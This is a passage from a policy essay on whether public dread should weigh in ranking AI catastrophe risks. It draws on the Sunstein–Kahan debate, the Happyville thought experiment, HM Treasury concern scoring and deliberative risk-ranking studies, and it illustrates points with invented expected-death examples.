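An example with invented figures shows whether premiums of this size could change a ranking. In domain A, AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people, so the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. In domain B, AI causes 100 separate deaths every year. Ranking by expected harm puts B first. A would come first only if each death there counted more than ten times as much as a death in B.

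Almost none of the measured premiums are that large. The revised Underground premium was 1.16, terrorism deaths counted almost twice as much as deaths in natural disasters, and lung cancer deaths counted about three times as much as traffic deaths. Even a factor of three would only raise A's weighted total to 30.

Chilton and colleagues' result for train accidents comes closest to putting A ahead. With a weight of 8.65, A's total would be 86.5, just short of B's. Murder would have a higher weight and might put A ahead, so the most dreaded deaths could change the order. But the median for train accidents would give A a total of 31, and the trimmed arithmetic mean would give it 1,850, so an assessor who used this study to put A first would be relying on the choice of average.

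Under the N^k formula, a death in an event that kills 10,000 people counts 10,000^(k − 1) times as much as a separate death. For it to count ten times as much, k would have to be 1.25, which is stronger catastrophe aversion than the experiments suggest. The Underground participants' answers implied a k below 1, and the answers of Rheinberger's participants gave no reason to set k above 1.

Now suppose that the assessors have misjudged A, and that the true chance is 1 in 100 a year. The expected harm becomes 100 deaths, the same as in B, without any extra weight for dread. The weight that A needs to equal B depends on its probability:

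| Yearly chance of the event in A | Expected deaths a year in A | Weight at which A equals B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 300 | 33 | 3 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |

A dread premium of two or three can change the order only if the probability is already close to 1 in 100. If the assessors can only narrow the probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, their uncertainty covers a factor of 100, far more than most estimates of the premium. A range that wide would not be surprising for an event that has never happened. Two assessors who agree on the value of preventing a dreaded death could then still rank A and B in opposite orders, because one thinks the event is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

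## Is public fear a mistake to correct or a value to respect?

In studies of the dread premium, researchers told people how many lives each option would save. Outside such studies, it is harder to tell what a person's fear is based on. Someone who fears an AI-enabled epidemic may think one is likely, which is a belief about probability. They may think it especially bad to die from a risk they never accepted, which is a value. They may also doubt that AI companies and regulators would tell them the truth, which is a judgement about trust.

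Much of the legal and philosophical debate about public fear comes from disagreement over whether a given fear consists mostly of beliefs about probability, values, or distrust of an institution. Evidence can show that a belief about probability is wrong. People can criticise a value as unjust, but statistics can't refute it. Whether distrust is reasonable depends on how the institution has behaved.

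### The case for correction

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, made an influential case for treating public fear as a mistake to correct in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He argued that public alarm, reactions in Congress and technical uncertainty reinforced one another, so regulators spent huge sums on small risks. One of his examples was a lawsuit over a waste dump in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. Children could safely have eaten small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and spending another $9.3 million on cleanup would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

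This argument's moral force comes from the people the money could have saved. Suppose $10 million would prevent either one death at a feared waste site or 20 deaths through vaccination. If the government chooses the waste site because people wrongly believe it is killing hundreds, 19 more people die than necessary. Nobody can identify in advance the people vaccination would save, so they don't campaign for their own protection.

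Sunstein (2001) similarly argued in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy follows the statistical evidence instead. He held that actual risk, rather than perceived risk, is usually what matters. Viscusi, the economist who studied Superfund clean-ups, also wanted governments to use the best estimates of risk.

Sunstein also argued that expensive regulation can kill people by making them poorer, since poorer people tend to die younger. For example, if every $20 million of lost income caused one extra death (an invented figure), a rule that cost $100 million and saved two lives would cause five deaths. A critical review of his book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he had no controlled experiments or statistical analyses to show that regulations typically increase poverty. The simpler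 argument about vaccination doesn't assume that regulation makes people poorer, but it does assume that the money could be spent on vaccination instead. The law often prevented such transfers at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Sunstein wanted regulators to consider more than costs and deaths. In a chapter of his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which appeared online as *Costs and Benefits* (2012), he wrote that efficiency was relevant but hardly the only goal of regulation. He argued that democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their "blunders". Under this rule, the argument for correcting public fear is mainly about people's beliefs, and the rule leaves open how much of a given fear is a blunder.

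### What expected harm leaves out

Slovic replied that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts omit. In 1995 Richard Pildes and Sunstein himself argued similarly that people who judge a risk by whether it is voluntary, controllable or fairly distributed may be using different values from the experts rather than making a mistake. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette had gone further in her 1991 book *Risk and Rationality*, arguing that experts' assessments contain value judgements, so people who reject them aren't necessarily rejecting science.

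Fairness is the clearest example of what a total can leave out. Suppose a landfill saves each of 1,000 townspeople $100 a year but harms ten neighbours by the equivalent of $2,000 each. The town as a whole gains $80,000. The landfill would pass many cost-benefit analyses because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) proposed a stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The landfill would fail unless the neighbours received enough to make up for their losses. Fischhoff compares a worker who chooses to live beside a plant for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived. Both may face the same chance of illness, but only the worker chose that risk and gets something in return.

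If applied strictly, this test would let one unlucky person block a technology that helps millions. Fischhoff intended it as a starting point, and a technology that failed could still get an exemption. He also acknowledged that nobody can interview everyone about every risk. Regulators would have to learn what trade-offs most people would accept if they understood the risks and benefits. His test therefore gives weight to people's values but not to their factual errors.

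The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the individual's right not to be exposed to risk. He argues that others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, a company can't justify endangering people merely by showing that the expected harm is small compared with the total benefit.

These arguments justify giving weight to consent, control and fairness, but not to everything that raises a dread score. People may dread a hazard because it is unfair or because a film made it vivid, and only the unfairness gives a regulator a moral reason to treat it differently. Fraud and discrimination can be imposed and unfair without scoring high on dread, so an assessor who used dread as a substitute for fairness would miss some of the most unfair harms.

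### Whether emotion helps people see what matters

Some defenders of public fear object to contrasting emotion with reason. The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice morally important features of a risk. Someone who feels nothing about neighbours living beside a toxic dump may know the cancer statistics and still not see what is morally wrong with the situation.

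In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Dan Kahan makes a related argument about law. He draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgements of value. Fear, for example, is the appropriate response of someone who values their own or another person's safety when something threatens it. Kahan thinks a cost-benefit analysis can miss what troubles people. Some opponents of nuclear power object to leaving toxic waste for future generations, and telling these opponents how likely those generations are to find a solution doesn't answer that objection.

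Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that feelings strongly influenced people's opinions on whether the risks of nanotechnology would outweigh its benefits. Roughly 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but nearly 90% had an opinion. Feelings had more influence on participants who already knew something about the subject, and on those who received information during the study. We would expect the opposite if emotion were only a shortcut for people who lack information.

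This is evidence against the idea that emotion only fills gaps in knowledge. It doesn't show that the feelings were appropriate, because people can also use new information to defend a prejudice. Kahan says the study doesn't settle the question. If emotions are judgements, they can also be criticised as wrong. His example is patients who fear catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accept much larger surgical risks. Their fear may express contempt for people they associate with AIDS, which a regulator would have no reason to respect.

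### The argument over *Laws of Fear*

The best-known exchange on this question began with *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005). Their central idea was cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of a good society. They classified these views by whether people prefer hierarchy or equality, and individual or collective solutions. Someone who favours hierarchy and individual enterprise tends to think industry is safe, because regulating it would imply that business leaders and markets had failed. An egalitarian who distrusts industry more readily believes that it is dangerous.

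Sunstein's account did not easily explain why the public is so often divided. If everybody uses the same mental shortcuts, people should make similar mistakes, yet Americans disagree sharply over guns, nuclear power and climate change. Kahan and colleagues concluded that many fears Sunstein called irrational expressed cultural values. Leaving decisions to experts would therefore remove those values from the law along with the errors. Kahan (2005) wrote in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* that experts may know more about the size of a risk but "have no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express.

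Sunstein replied that cultural cognition was largely a result of bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to process information. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), he accepted that officials should not neglect people's values, but thought it "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

Kahan and his colleagues spent the next ten years testing this reply. If cultural disagreements came from careless thinking, the most careful thinkers should have agreed more. In several surveys, they disagreed the most, on subjects including climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

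An experiment showed how this could happen. Participants saw a table of results from a fictional study and had to compare proportions to tell whether a treatment had helped. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got the right answer, but people who were better with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped people much more if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about the results than those who were less good with numbers.

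These results weaken Sunstein's explanation more than his conclusion. A belief reached by careful reasoning can still be false, and people may die if the government acts on it. Replying to Sunstein in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) denied that ordinary biases explained cultural cognition, but said only that beliefs formed in this way should "sometimes" guide the law. They admitted some ambivalence about when, and said they had overstated their position if they seemed to want the law to respect every such belief.

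Sunstein's explanation fits other hazards better. Americans are not culturally divided over artificial sweeteners, mobile-phone radiation or genetically modified food, and on these subjects scientifically literate people are more likely to agree with the experts, whatever their politics. American opinion about AI has begun to divide along political lines, so AI may be becoming one of the contested hazards. Better information alone may then not bring opinions about it together.

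### Which cultural commitments deserve weight

One way to separate a belief from a value is to ask what people would want if they had the facts right. Suppose an egalitarian wants to ban a chemical because she believes it causes cancer. If the chemical is harmless and she would drop her demand on learning this, a regulator who refuses the ban is not overriding her values. If she would still want the ban, she needs another reason, and a general dislike of the chemical industry is a poor reason to forbid something harmless. Similarly, a supporter of free enterprise who still opposed any limit after learning that the chemical was deadly would have to explain why the victims' health mattered so little.

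This test gives more weight to values that affect how much protection people want. Two people can agree that a chemical causes one death a year and disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, and no expert can show that either has made a factual mistake.

Officials can't easily find out what people would want if they were better informed, though. Cost-benefit analysts try to estimate it by combining scientific estimates of risk with the amounts people are willing to pay for safety. But those amounts reflect the same biases as other judgements about risk. Some people also refuse to put a price on safety, and analysts often discard their answers.

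Kahan also worried about giving cultural values too much influence. He argued that some people support laws on drugs or sex less to protect public health than to mark other people as deviant. A liberal state is not supposed to take sides in that way. He suggested, half seriously, that the dry language of costs and benefits might help by concealing which group's values a regulation favours. But people can't challenge a value judgement if they don't know that someone has made it.

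### Whether experts have the same biases

The case for insulated experts depends on experts making fewer mistakes than the public. Kahan cites Slovic's evidence that feelings and political outlook influence scientists' judgements of risk in much the same way as other people's, and adds that scientists also disagree along cultural lines.

Regulators can be biased even without public pressure. *Behavioral Public Choice*, Brookings' summary of a paper by Ted Gayer and Viscusi, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency gives more weight to a new drug's possible harms than to its possible benefits, which delays drugs that could help patients. People injured by a bad drug can identify the cause, while people who die waiting for a good one usually can't. Viscusi therefore supports correcting the public's errors but doesn't assume that government agencies are free of them.

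Bias among experts is a reason to check their estimates against data where possible, and against the estimates of other experts who don't share their employer or outlook. Comparing experts matters most for unprecedented AI catastrophes, because there are no past deaths to check an estimate against. Expert bias is not a reason to trust the public's estimates instead, since the public may exaggerate a risk even more than experts do.

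Experts have even less claim to deference on questions of value. Fischhoff warned regulators not to rely on professionals' guesses about what the public wants, because professionals disagree about this and have little regular contact with the public.

### Happyville, a town afraid of safe water

The economist Paul Portney isolated the problem in a 1992 thought experiment, *Trouble in Happyville*. A town's 1,000 adults all believe that a natural substance in their drinking water causes cancer, and each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The director of environmental protection had ten of the world's best risk assessors examine the substance, and all would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director has explained this clearly and repeatedly, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain afraid. Portney asks whether the director should treat the water.

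Robert Pollak, another economist, took up the case in 1998 in *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Cost-benefit analysis normally values a benefit by what people would pay for it. The residents would together pay $1 million a year, but the experts think they would get no protection from cancer in return. The analyst has to decide whether to accept people's valuations when they come from beliefs the analyst rejects.

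In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compared two kinds of well-meaning director. A populist director maximises welfare according to the citizens' beliefs, and so may treat the water. A paternalistic director uses the official estimate, which seems to rule out treatment. But Salanié and Treich showed that even a paternalistic director might treat the water, because they have to consider how citizens respond to regulation.

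Bottled water shows how this could happen. Suppose each resident spends $600 a year on bottled water and would stop if the town treated the supply. If treatment costs $500 a year per resident, it saves each of them $100, even though the tap water was always safe. The paternalist would then approve treatment without accepting the residents' belief that the water is unsafe. If treatment costs $900, the saving on bottled water is too small to justify it.

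The populist answer looks less attractive when the public underestimates a risk. If the residents wrongly believed that dangerous water was safe, they would pay nothing for treatment, and a director who always followed their beliefs would let them fall ill. Residents of real towns also disagree about risks more than those of Happyville. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, point out that members of the public differ in their perceptions from one another as well as from experts, so a populist would first have to decide whose beliefs to follow.

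### When distrust makes fear reasonable

Ten experts have told the residents that the water is safe. How much this should reassure them depends on what they think officials would have said if it were dangerous, so their fear may not be as irrational as it looks.

Suppose the residents start with a 20% belief that the water is dangerous, and that officials would certainly call safe water safe. If the residents think officials would call dangerous water safe only 1% of the time, the announcement should lower their belief to about 0.2%. If they think officials would do so 90% of the time, it should lower it only to about 18%. The calculation for the second case is:

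(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18

Both groups of residents start with the same belief, hear the same announcement and reason correctly. The second group's fear is mistaken only if its distrust of the officials is mistaken. If officials have hidden dangers before, repeating the announcement more skilfully will do little good, but a test by a laboratory the residents chose might persuade them.

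Distrust can also be a reason for caution when people agree about the danger. A chemical plant may be safe if its owner follows the rules, but someone who doubts the owner will follow them has a reason to oppose the plant even if they accept the toxicology report. This doubt belongs in an estimate of expected harm because careless management makes an accident more likely, and an assessor who dismissed it as emotion would underestimate the risk.

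### Fear as a harm in itself

Even when a fear is mistaken, the people who feel it suffer. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, argues that regulators should count fear and anxiety among the harms of a hazard, along with deaths and injuries. He treats fear as one effect on welfare among many, which the others can outweigh, and he doesn't want perceived risk to determine regulation.

Adler proposes that regulators measure fear the way they already measure minor symptoms such as headaches and coughs. They would predict how many "fear-days" a regulation would prevent, then multiply that number by a standard price per day. Interviewers would set the price by asking people what they would pay to avoid a day of fear.

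In the Happyville example, if each resident is afraid on 80 days a year and a day of fear costs $5, ending the fear would be worth $400 per resident. Adding the $600 saved on bottled water would make treatment worth $1,000, enough to justify a cost of $900. But the director must not add the $400 to the $1,000 that residents say they would pay, because that amount already includes payment for relief from fear.

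One objection is that information could reduce the fear more cheaply. If a campaign cost $50 per resident and halved both the fear and the spending on bottled water, its benefit would be $500 per resident, for a net gain of $450. Treatment at $900 has a net gain of $100. After the campaign, the remaining fear and bottled water would cost $500 per resident, so treatment would no longer be worthwhile.

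This objection depends on information correcting people's fears, and in Happyville information has already failed. Sunstein himself doubted that officials could calm people by stressing how unlikely a danger was, since even reassuring discussion of it can increase concern. In a passage Kahan quotes, Sunstein suggested that the best approach might be to "change the subject". Kahan was more hopeful, because he thought people would accept sound information if it didn't seem to threaten their group's values. Changing the subject might reduce fear-days, but it would leave false beliefs in place and could hide a real danger if the officials were wrong.

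Counting fear as a harm could also reward people for spreading it. A campaigner or newspaper that frightened more residents would raise the measured benefit of regulation even if the water stayed the same. This is a reason to measure fear carefully, but the residents' anxiety is still real.

### When there is no agreed estimate

Happyville is an easy case in one important way, because all ten assessors agree. Suppose instead that five think the water is harmless and five think it gives each resident a 1-in-1,000 chance of fatal cancer every year. If the town values preventing a death at $9 million, treatment at $900,000 a year is worthwhile if it prevents at least 0.1 deaths a year, which is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of the 1,000 residents. The director's estimate of the risk would reach that level even if she gave the worried assessors only a 10% chance of being right. She could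 then treat the water on expert advice alone, and the residents' fear would no longer look like a mistake.

AI catastrophes are closer to this second version of Happyville. If credible experts put the yearly chance of some disaster anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a citizen who believes it is 1 in 200 has made no error those experts can identify. A government can't use Sunstein's rule about blunders to choose among several defensible beliefs. Experts can say what range the evidence allows, but choosing how cautious to be within that range also depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly or too late. The public has as much right as the experts to judge that.

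Disagreement among experts doesn't make every fear reasonable. A citizen who puts the chance at 1 in 2 is well outside that range, and so is one who is certain that nothing can happen. Strong feelings are not evidence that the higher estimates are right. Some beliefs about AI, such as whether a particular model gives useful help to someone trying to grow a pathogen, can be checked even when the probability of catastrophe can't. Where a good test exists, the case for correcting false beliefs is almost as strong as it was for the water.

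Trust matters more when experts disagree, because people who can't check an estimate against past deaths have to consider who made it. AI companies run many of the tests of their own models and profit from releasing them. Someone who discounts a company's reassurance for that reason may know as much about the chance of a catastrophe as the company's staff do, and simply trust them less.

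## How can a ranking of AI risks take public fear into account?

An institution that ranks AI risks can study public fear separately from the risks themselves. Experts estimate how much harm each risk is likely to cause, while a concern assessment identifies what the public fears about it and why. Governments and researchers developed ways of doing this for other hazards more than 20 years ago, and most of the steps would carry over to AI.

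### Scoring public concern

HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) sets out ten steps for British officials. They check that the government has a reason to act, have experts estimate the risk, and assess public concern. They then decide how far to involve the public and publish how they will reach a decision. They draw up options only after these steps, then compare the monetary and other costs and benefits, explain their choice, put it into practice and monitor the results.

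The concern assessment has six indicators, which the Treasury took from psychometric research. Officials score each one from 1 to 5:

| Indicator | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | People know the hazard well | The hazard is wholly new |
| Understanding | Most people understand it in detail | Nobody understands it well |
| Fairness | Harms and rewards fall fairly | A small minority gains at everyone else's extreme expense |
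| Fear | Effects are trivial and temporary | Effects are catastrophic, permanent and highly feared |
| Control | People choose the risk and control it fully | Others impose it and people can't control it at all |
| Trust | People trust whoever creates and manages the risk | People distrust both |

The scores come from interviews, focus groups and media coverage. HM Treasury prefers guided discussion to a questionnaire and suggests starting with very open questions, because information given too early can shape the answers. People also interpret the same question differently. An American survey asked how likely a person was to catch the AIDS virus from sharing plates, forks or glasses with someone who had AIDS. When Fischhoff asked people what they thought this meant, 39% imagined sharing once, 20% several times and 28% routinely. A question about "AI cyberattacks" would be at least as open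 to interpretation.

Officials don't add up the six scores. HM Treasury explains that the indicators overlap, and that a total would hide the reasons for the concern and disagreements between groups. Someone who distrusts a company may also fear its product more and feel less in control of it, so a total could count the same distrust three times.

The separate scores are more useful because they suggest different responses. If experts understand a hazard well but the public doesn't, officials can provide better information. If experts don't understand it either, officials may need to pay for research. If the problem is distrust, an independent body may need to check the evidence. For example, if someone fears AI-enabled biological attacks mainly because they distrust the companies' own tests, an outside tester might help them more than additional testing of biological risks would.

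Public concern can still justify more spending than the expected harm alone would. HM Treasury wants officials to look first for a cheaper way to address the concern, and to show people what else the money could do before asking whether the extra cost is worth it. If people still want the spending, officials should publish their reasons and review the decision periodically.

HM Treasury also recommends calculating a "switching value", the extra weight at which a decision would change. The switching value is ten in the earlier example, where domains A and B have 10 and 100 expected deaths a year.

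In 2005, the International Risk Governance Council published a framework that pairs a scientific risk assessment with a concern assessment. The concern assessment covers people's perceptions, the social and economic consequences, and the potential for political conflict. Decision makers use both assessments to judge whether a risk is acceptable, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable.

Ortwin Renn, the sociologist who led that work, also designed a "risk management ladder". Experts routinely handle well-understood risks, and more people take part as uncertainty and disagreement increase. Ordinary fraud would probably be near the bottom of the ladder and an AI-enabled pandemic near the top.

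### Letting people rank risks with the numbers in front of them

A concern assessment describes what people fear but doesn't rank the risks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for ranking them, which Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. Experts define the risks and summarise each one on a standard sheet, and lay people or other groups use the sheets to rank them. The researchers tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictional middle school, including bus accidents, food poisoning and lightning.

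The sheets give facts that tend to make people dread a risk, and readers decide how much those facts matter. Fischhoff and Willis explain in *Adolescent Vulnerability* that the sheets represent dread by the largest number of deaths in a single episode and by how far students or parents can control their exposure. The sheets represent unfamiliarity by the quality of scientific understanding and the delay before any health effects. They also give low, best and high estimates of yearly deaths, illnesses and injuries. To show whether a risk falls unfairly on some students, they state the chance of death for both the average student and the student most at risk.

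The ranking follows the stages used in a later study. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks privately. They then rank the attributes, such as yearly deaths and control, by importance, and the organisers calculate the order of risks this implies. Participants consider why the two orders differ, then discuss the risks and agree on a group ranking. Finally, each person ranks the risks privately again, so nobody has to accept the group's view.

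*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers. Individuals and groups ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about the importance of the attributes. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. Agreement was lower for one set of risks that the researchers called "high-variance". Because the participants were risk managers, the result is only indirect evidence about how well the method works with the public.

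### A test with homeland security risks

In 2012, researchers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security tried the method on disasters, accidents and terrorism. They recruited 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica, who each spent five or six hours ranking ten hazards in one of three groups. The sheets described 17 attributes of each hazard, and the researchers had reviewed more than 400 publications to write them. These are the rankings for six of the hazards:

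| Hazard | Final rank, average of individuals | Ranks given by the three groups | Rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 4 (tied) |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5 | 3, 1, 6 | 2 |
| Anthrax attack | 9 | 9, 10, 9 | 6 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 10 |

The participants' average ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by expected deaths, and it did not put the most frightening hazards first. They ranked an anthrax attack lower than its expected deaths would suggest. They disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, mainly because they disagreed about how likely it was. Some argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought one eventually would. They couldn't settle this from the sheets, because nuclear terrorism had the widest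 range of estimates of all ten hazards. A panel on AI catastrophes would probably have the same difficulty.

Agreement between participants increased in all three groups, from 0.29 to 0.77, 0.44 to 0.54 and 0.15 to 0.54, though the rise in the second group could have been due to chance. Participants said they had learned from the sheets and the discussion, and the groups had welcomed different opinions. But their final rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than their own first attempt. Some may have changed their minds because of a good argument and others because they were outnumbered, and the figures can't fully separate the two.

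The researchers also checked whether the availability heuristic affected the rankings. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, and a chemical spill happened on the morning of the third. Participants did not rank either type of hazard significantly higher afterward. But the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect.

The participants considered deaths per year and the greatest number of deaths in a single event among the three most important attributes, and scientific understanding and uncertainty among the three least important. This fits Slovic's finding that dread risk matters more than unknown risk. However, anyone who gave weight to both death figures may have counted the worst disaster twice, since the yearly average already includes it.

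The department's own priorities were different. Of the six threats, hazards and trends that its strategic review identified as driving homeland security risk, four concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters. But according to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the department later used an extended version of the method to prioritise threats that cross the country's borders, including terrorism, narcotics and diseases.

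### What an AI panel would need to know

An AI panel would need similar sheets. For domains A and B they might include the following invented entries:

| Attribute | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, best estimate | 10 | 100 |
| Expected deaths a year, low to high | 1 to 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Most deaths in a single event | 10,000 | 1 |
| Can people avoid exposure? | No | Partly |
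| Quality of scientific understanding | Poor | Good |

The ranking can only be as good as the sheets participants use. In 2012 the participants ranked cyberattacks last, but their sheets were written long before AI systems could carry out attacks themselves, so a panel today would need new estimates. If experts disagree about an AI risk, the sheet should include their disagreement. If it gave only the best estimate for domain A, participants wouldn't know that domain A's expected harm might equal domain B's.

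The organisers should also publish an account of the results alongside the final ranking. In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argued that decision makers need a "thick description" of the results, including where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks might cause problems. For AI, this description should also cover who took part, who wrote the sheets, and how the institution used the ranking. If an AI company chose the participants and wrote the sheets, people who distrust the company would have little reason to trust the result.

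### Ranking assessments instead of harms

A panel that ranks harms has not yet decided which of them to assess first. Testers could spend months on the largest harm and learn nothing that anybody could use. The value of an assessment depends on what people would do with the result:

deaths averted = expected deaths × chance that the assessment leads to new measures × share of the deaths those measures prevent

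Suppose domain A is expected to cause 10 deaths a year and domain B 100. An assessment of A has a 50% chance of leading to measures that would prevent 40% of its deaths, so on average it averts 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 deaths a year. An assessment of B has a 10% chance of leading to measures that would prevent 10% of its deaths, so on average it averts 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 death a year. Ranking the domains by deaths averted puts A first, even though its expected harm is a tenth of B's and the ranking gives no extra weight to dread.

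Staff time can reverse the order again. If assessing A takes 200 staff days and assessing B takes 50, assessing A averts one death a year for every 100 days of work and assessing B averts two. An institution that is short of staff should then start with B.

OpenAI's requirement that a capability be measurable is therefore easier to defend as a way of choosing assessments than as a judgement about which harms are worst. It also means an institution that leaves a domain out of its testing programme doesn't necessarily consider that domain harmless. The institution may think it already knows enough to act, or that regulators could do more about the harm than testers could.

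### When unfamiliarity makes an assessment more valuable

Assessing a risk can be especially valuable if experts know little about it, because the result is more likely to change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent the event in domain A, but costs as much as saving 20 lives a year by other means. If experts are sure that the event has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would save an average of 10 lives a year. It isn't worth its cost, and testing the risk again wouldn't change that conclusion.

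Now suppose the experts are unsure. They think there is a 1-in-11 chance that the yearly probability is 1 in 100, and a 10-in-11 chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is still 10 deaths a year. A perfect test could show which probability is right. If it were 1 in 100, the safeguard would save 100 lives a year and lose 20, a net gain of 80. The test has a 1-in-11 chance of producing that gain, so it is worth about 7 lives a year on average, whereas it was worth nothing when the experts were sure.

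If the safeguard led to the loss of only half a life a year, there would be no value in resolving the same uncertainty. The institution should then adopt the safeguard without waiting for a test, because it would save at least one life a year even at the lower probability.

Testing also can't resolve every uncertainty. HM Treasury suggests research as an obvious first step when a risk is unknown but potentially high, especially if public concern is high too. However, it warns that officials may not be able to design a study that answers the question. In this example, a test that missed the danger half the time would be worth half as much, and one that couldn't distinguish the two probabilities would be worth nothing.

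A risk can also be unfamiliar to the public but well known to experts. Unknown risk combines how little the public knows with how little experts know, so a high score doesn't show that an assessment would be useful. If biologists already know how well a model answers a certain kind of question, more tests won't inform the public better unless someone explains the results. An institution that wants to prioritize unfamiliar risks should therefore ask how much experts' estimates differ and whether a test could narrow the range.

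### Errors that distort the weight of fear

The easiest mistake is to count severity twice, first as expected harm and again as dread. When officials score fear with the Treasury's indicator, they consider how serious the harm is, whether it could be catastrophic and how many people it could affect. Expected harm already includes all of this, so multiplying expected deaths by a fear score would double-count the size of the disaster. Any extra weight for fear should cover only what the estimate of expected harm leaves out, such as victims' lack of choice about their exposure.

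Assessors can also list a cause and its effect as separate risks. Fischhoff and Willis give the example of a list of threats to young people that includes both bad outcomes and the conditions that lead to them. Automated AI research could likewise hasten other dangers. A ranking that included deaths from AI-assisted pandemics under both automated research and biological attack would count those deaths twice. Listing both is reasonable only if the institution divides the deaths between them, or if people object to automated research for some other reason.

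Fear can also influence the probability estimate. Suppose an assessor finds the event in domain A so alarming that she raises her estimate of its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300 without any new evidence. The expected harm rises from 10 deaths to 33. If the institution then gives these deaths a dread weight of three, the total becomes 100, the same as in domain B. Fear has then increased the total tenfold, although the published weight is only three.

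To prevent this, assessors could record their probability estimates and the evidence for them before they see the concern assessment. HM Treasury similarly relies mainly on people with relevant expertise to judge whether a concern about cause and effect or probability is valid. Assessors can still revise an estimate if a concern contains evidence. For example, if residents near a laboratory report that its staff often leave the doors unlocked, an accident there is more likely than the assessors thought.

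An institution can weight some harms more heavily than others without realizing it. Fischhoff and Willis point out that measuring harm in years of life lost gives more weight to the deaths of young people than counting every death equally. A list of risks with one entry for cyberattacks and five for kinds of biological weapon may also direct more testing to biology, although nobody decided that biology was more important. One precaution is to attach any extra weight to a feature of the risk, such as being involuntary, instead of to a domain, such as biology. If deaths from involuntary risks count double, they should count double in every domain, including those that nobody finds frightening.

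Finally, an institution may ask people to rank risks without giving them numerical estimates, so the ranking mixes their values with their beliefs about probability. Open interviews without numbers are still a good way to find out what people are worried about and which facts the sheets should include. These interviews should come before the ranking, and people should have the estimates when they rank the risks.

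### Publishing the order with and without the weight

The institution can calculate the ranking without any weight for public concern, then recalculate it with one or more weights and publish all the results. It should also vary the probabilities, which are often more uncertain than the weight. This table does so for domain A, using the staff days and effects given earlier for the two assessments. The assessment of domain B averts two deaths a year per 100 staff days in every case.

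| Yearly chance of the event in A | A, no extra weight | A, weight of 2 | A, weight of 3 | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | B, whatever the weight |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | B with no weight, a tie at 2, A at 3 |
| 1 in 300 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | A, whatever the weight |

The dread premium would have to reach ten to change the order of the harms, but only two to change the order of the assessments when the chance is 1 in 1,000. A premium of the size researchers have measured could therefore decide which assessment comes first, though it would be too small to reorder the harms.

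The weight matters only in the middle row. If the evidence pointed to a chance of about 1 in 1,000, the institution would have to justify its weight, and it could ask a panel that had seen the numbers whether the weight was reasonable. If the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, spending a few days narrowing that range might do more to settle the order than a long argument about dread.
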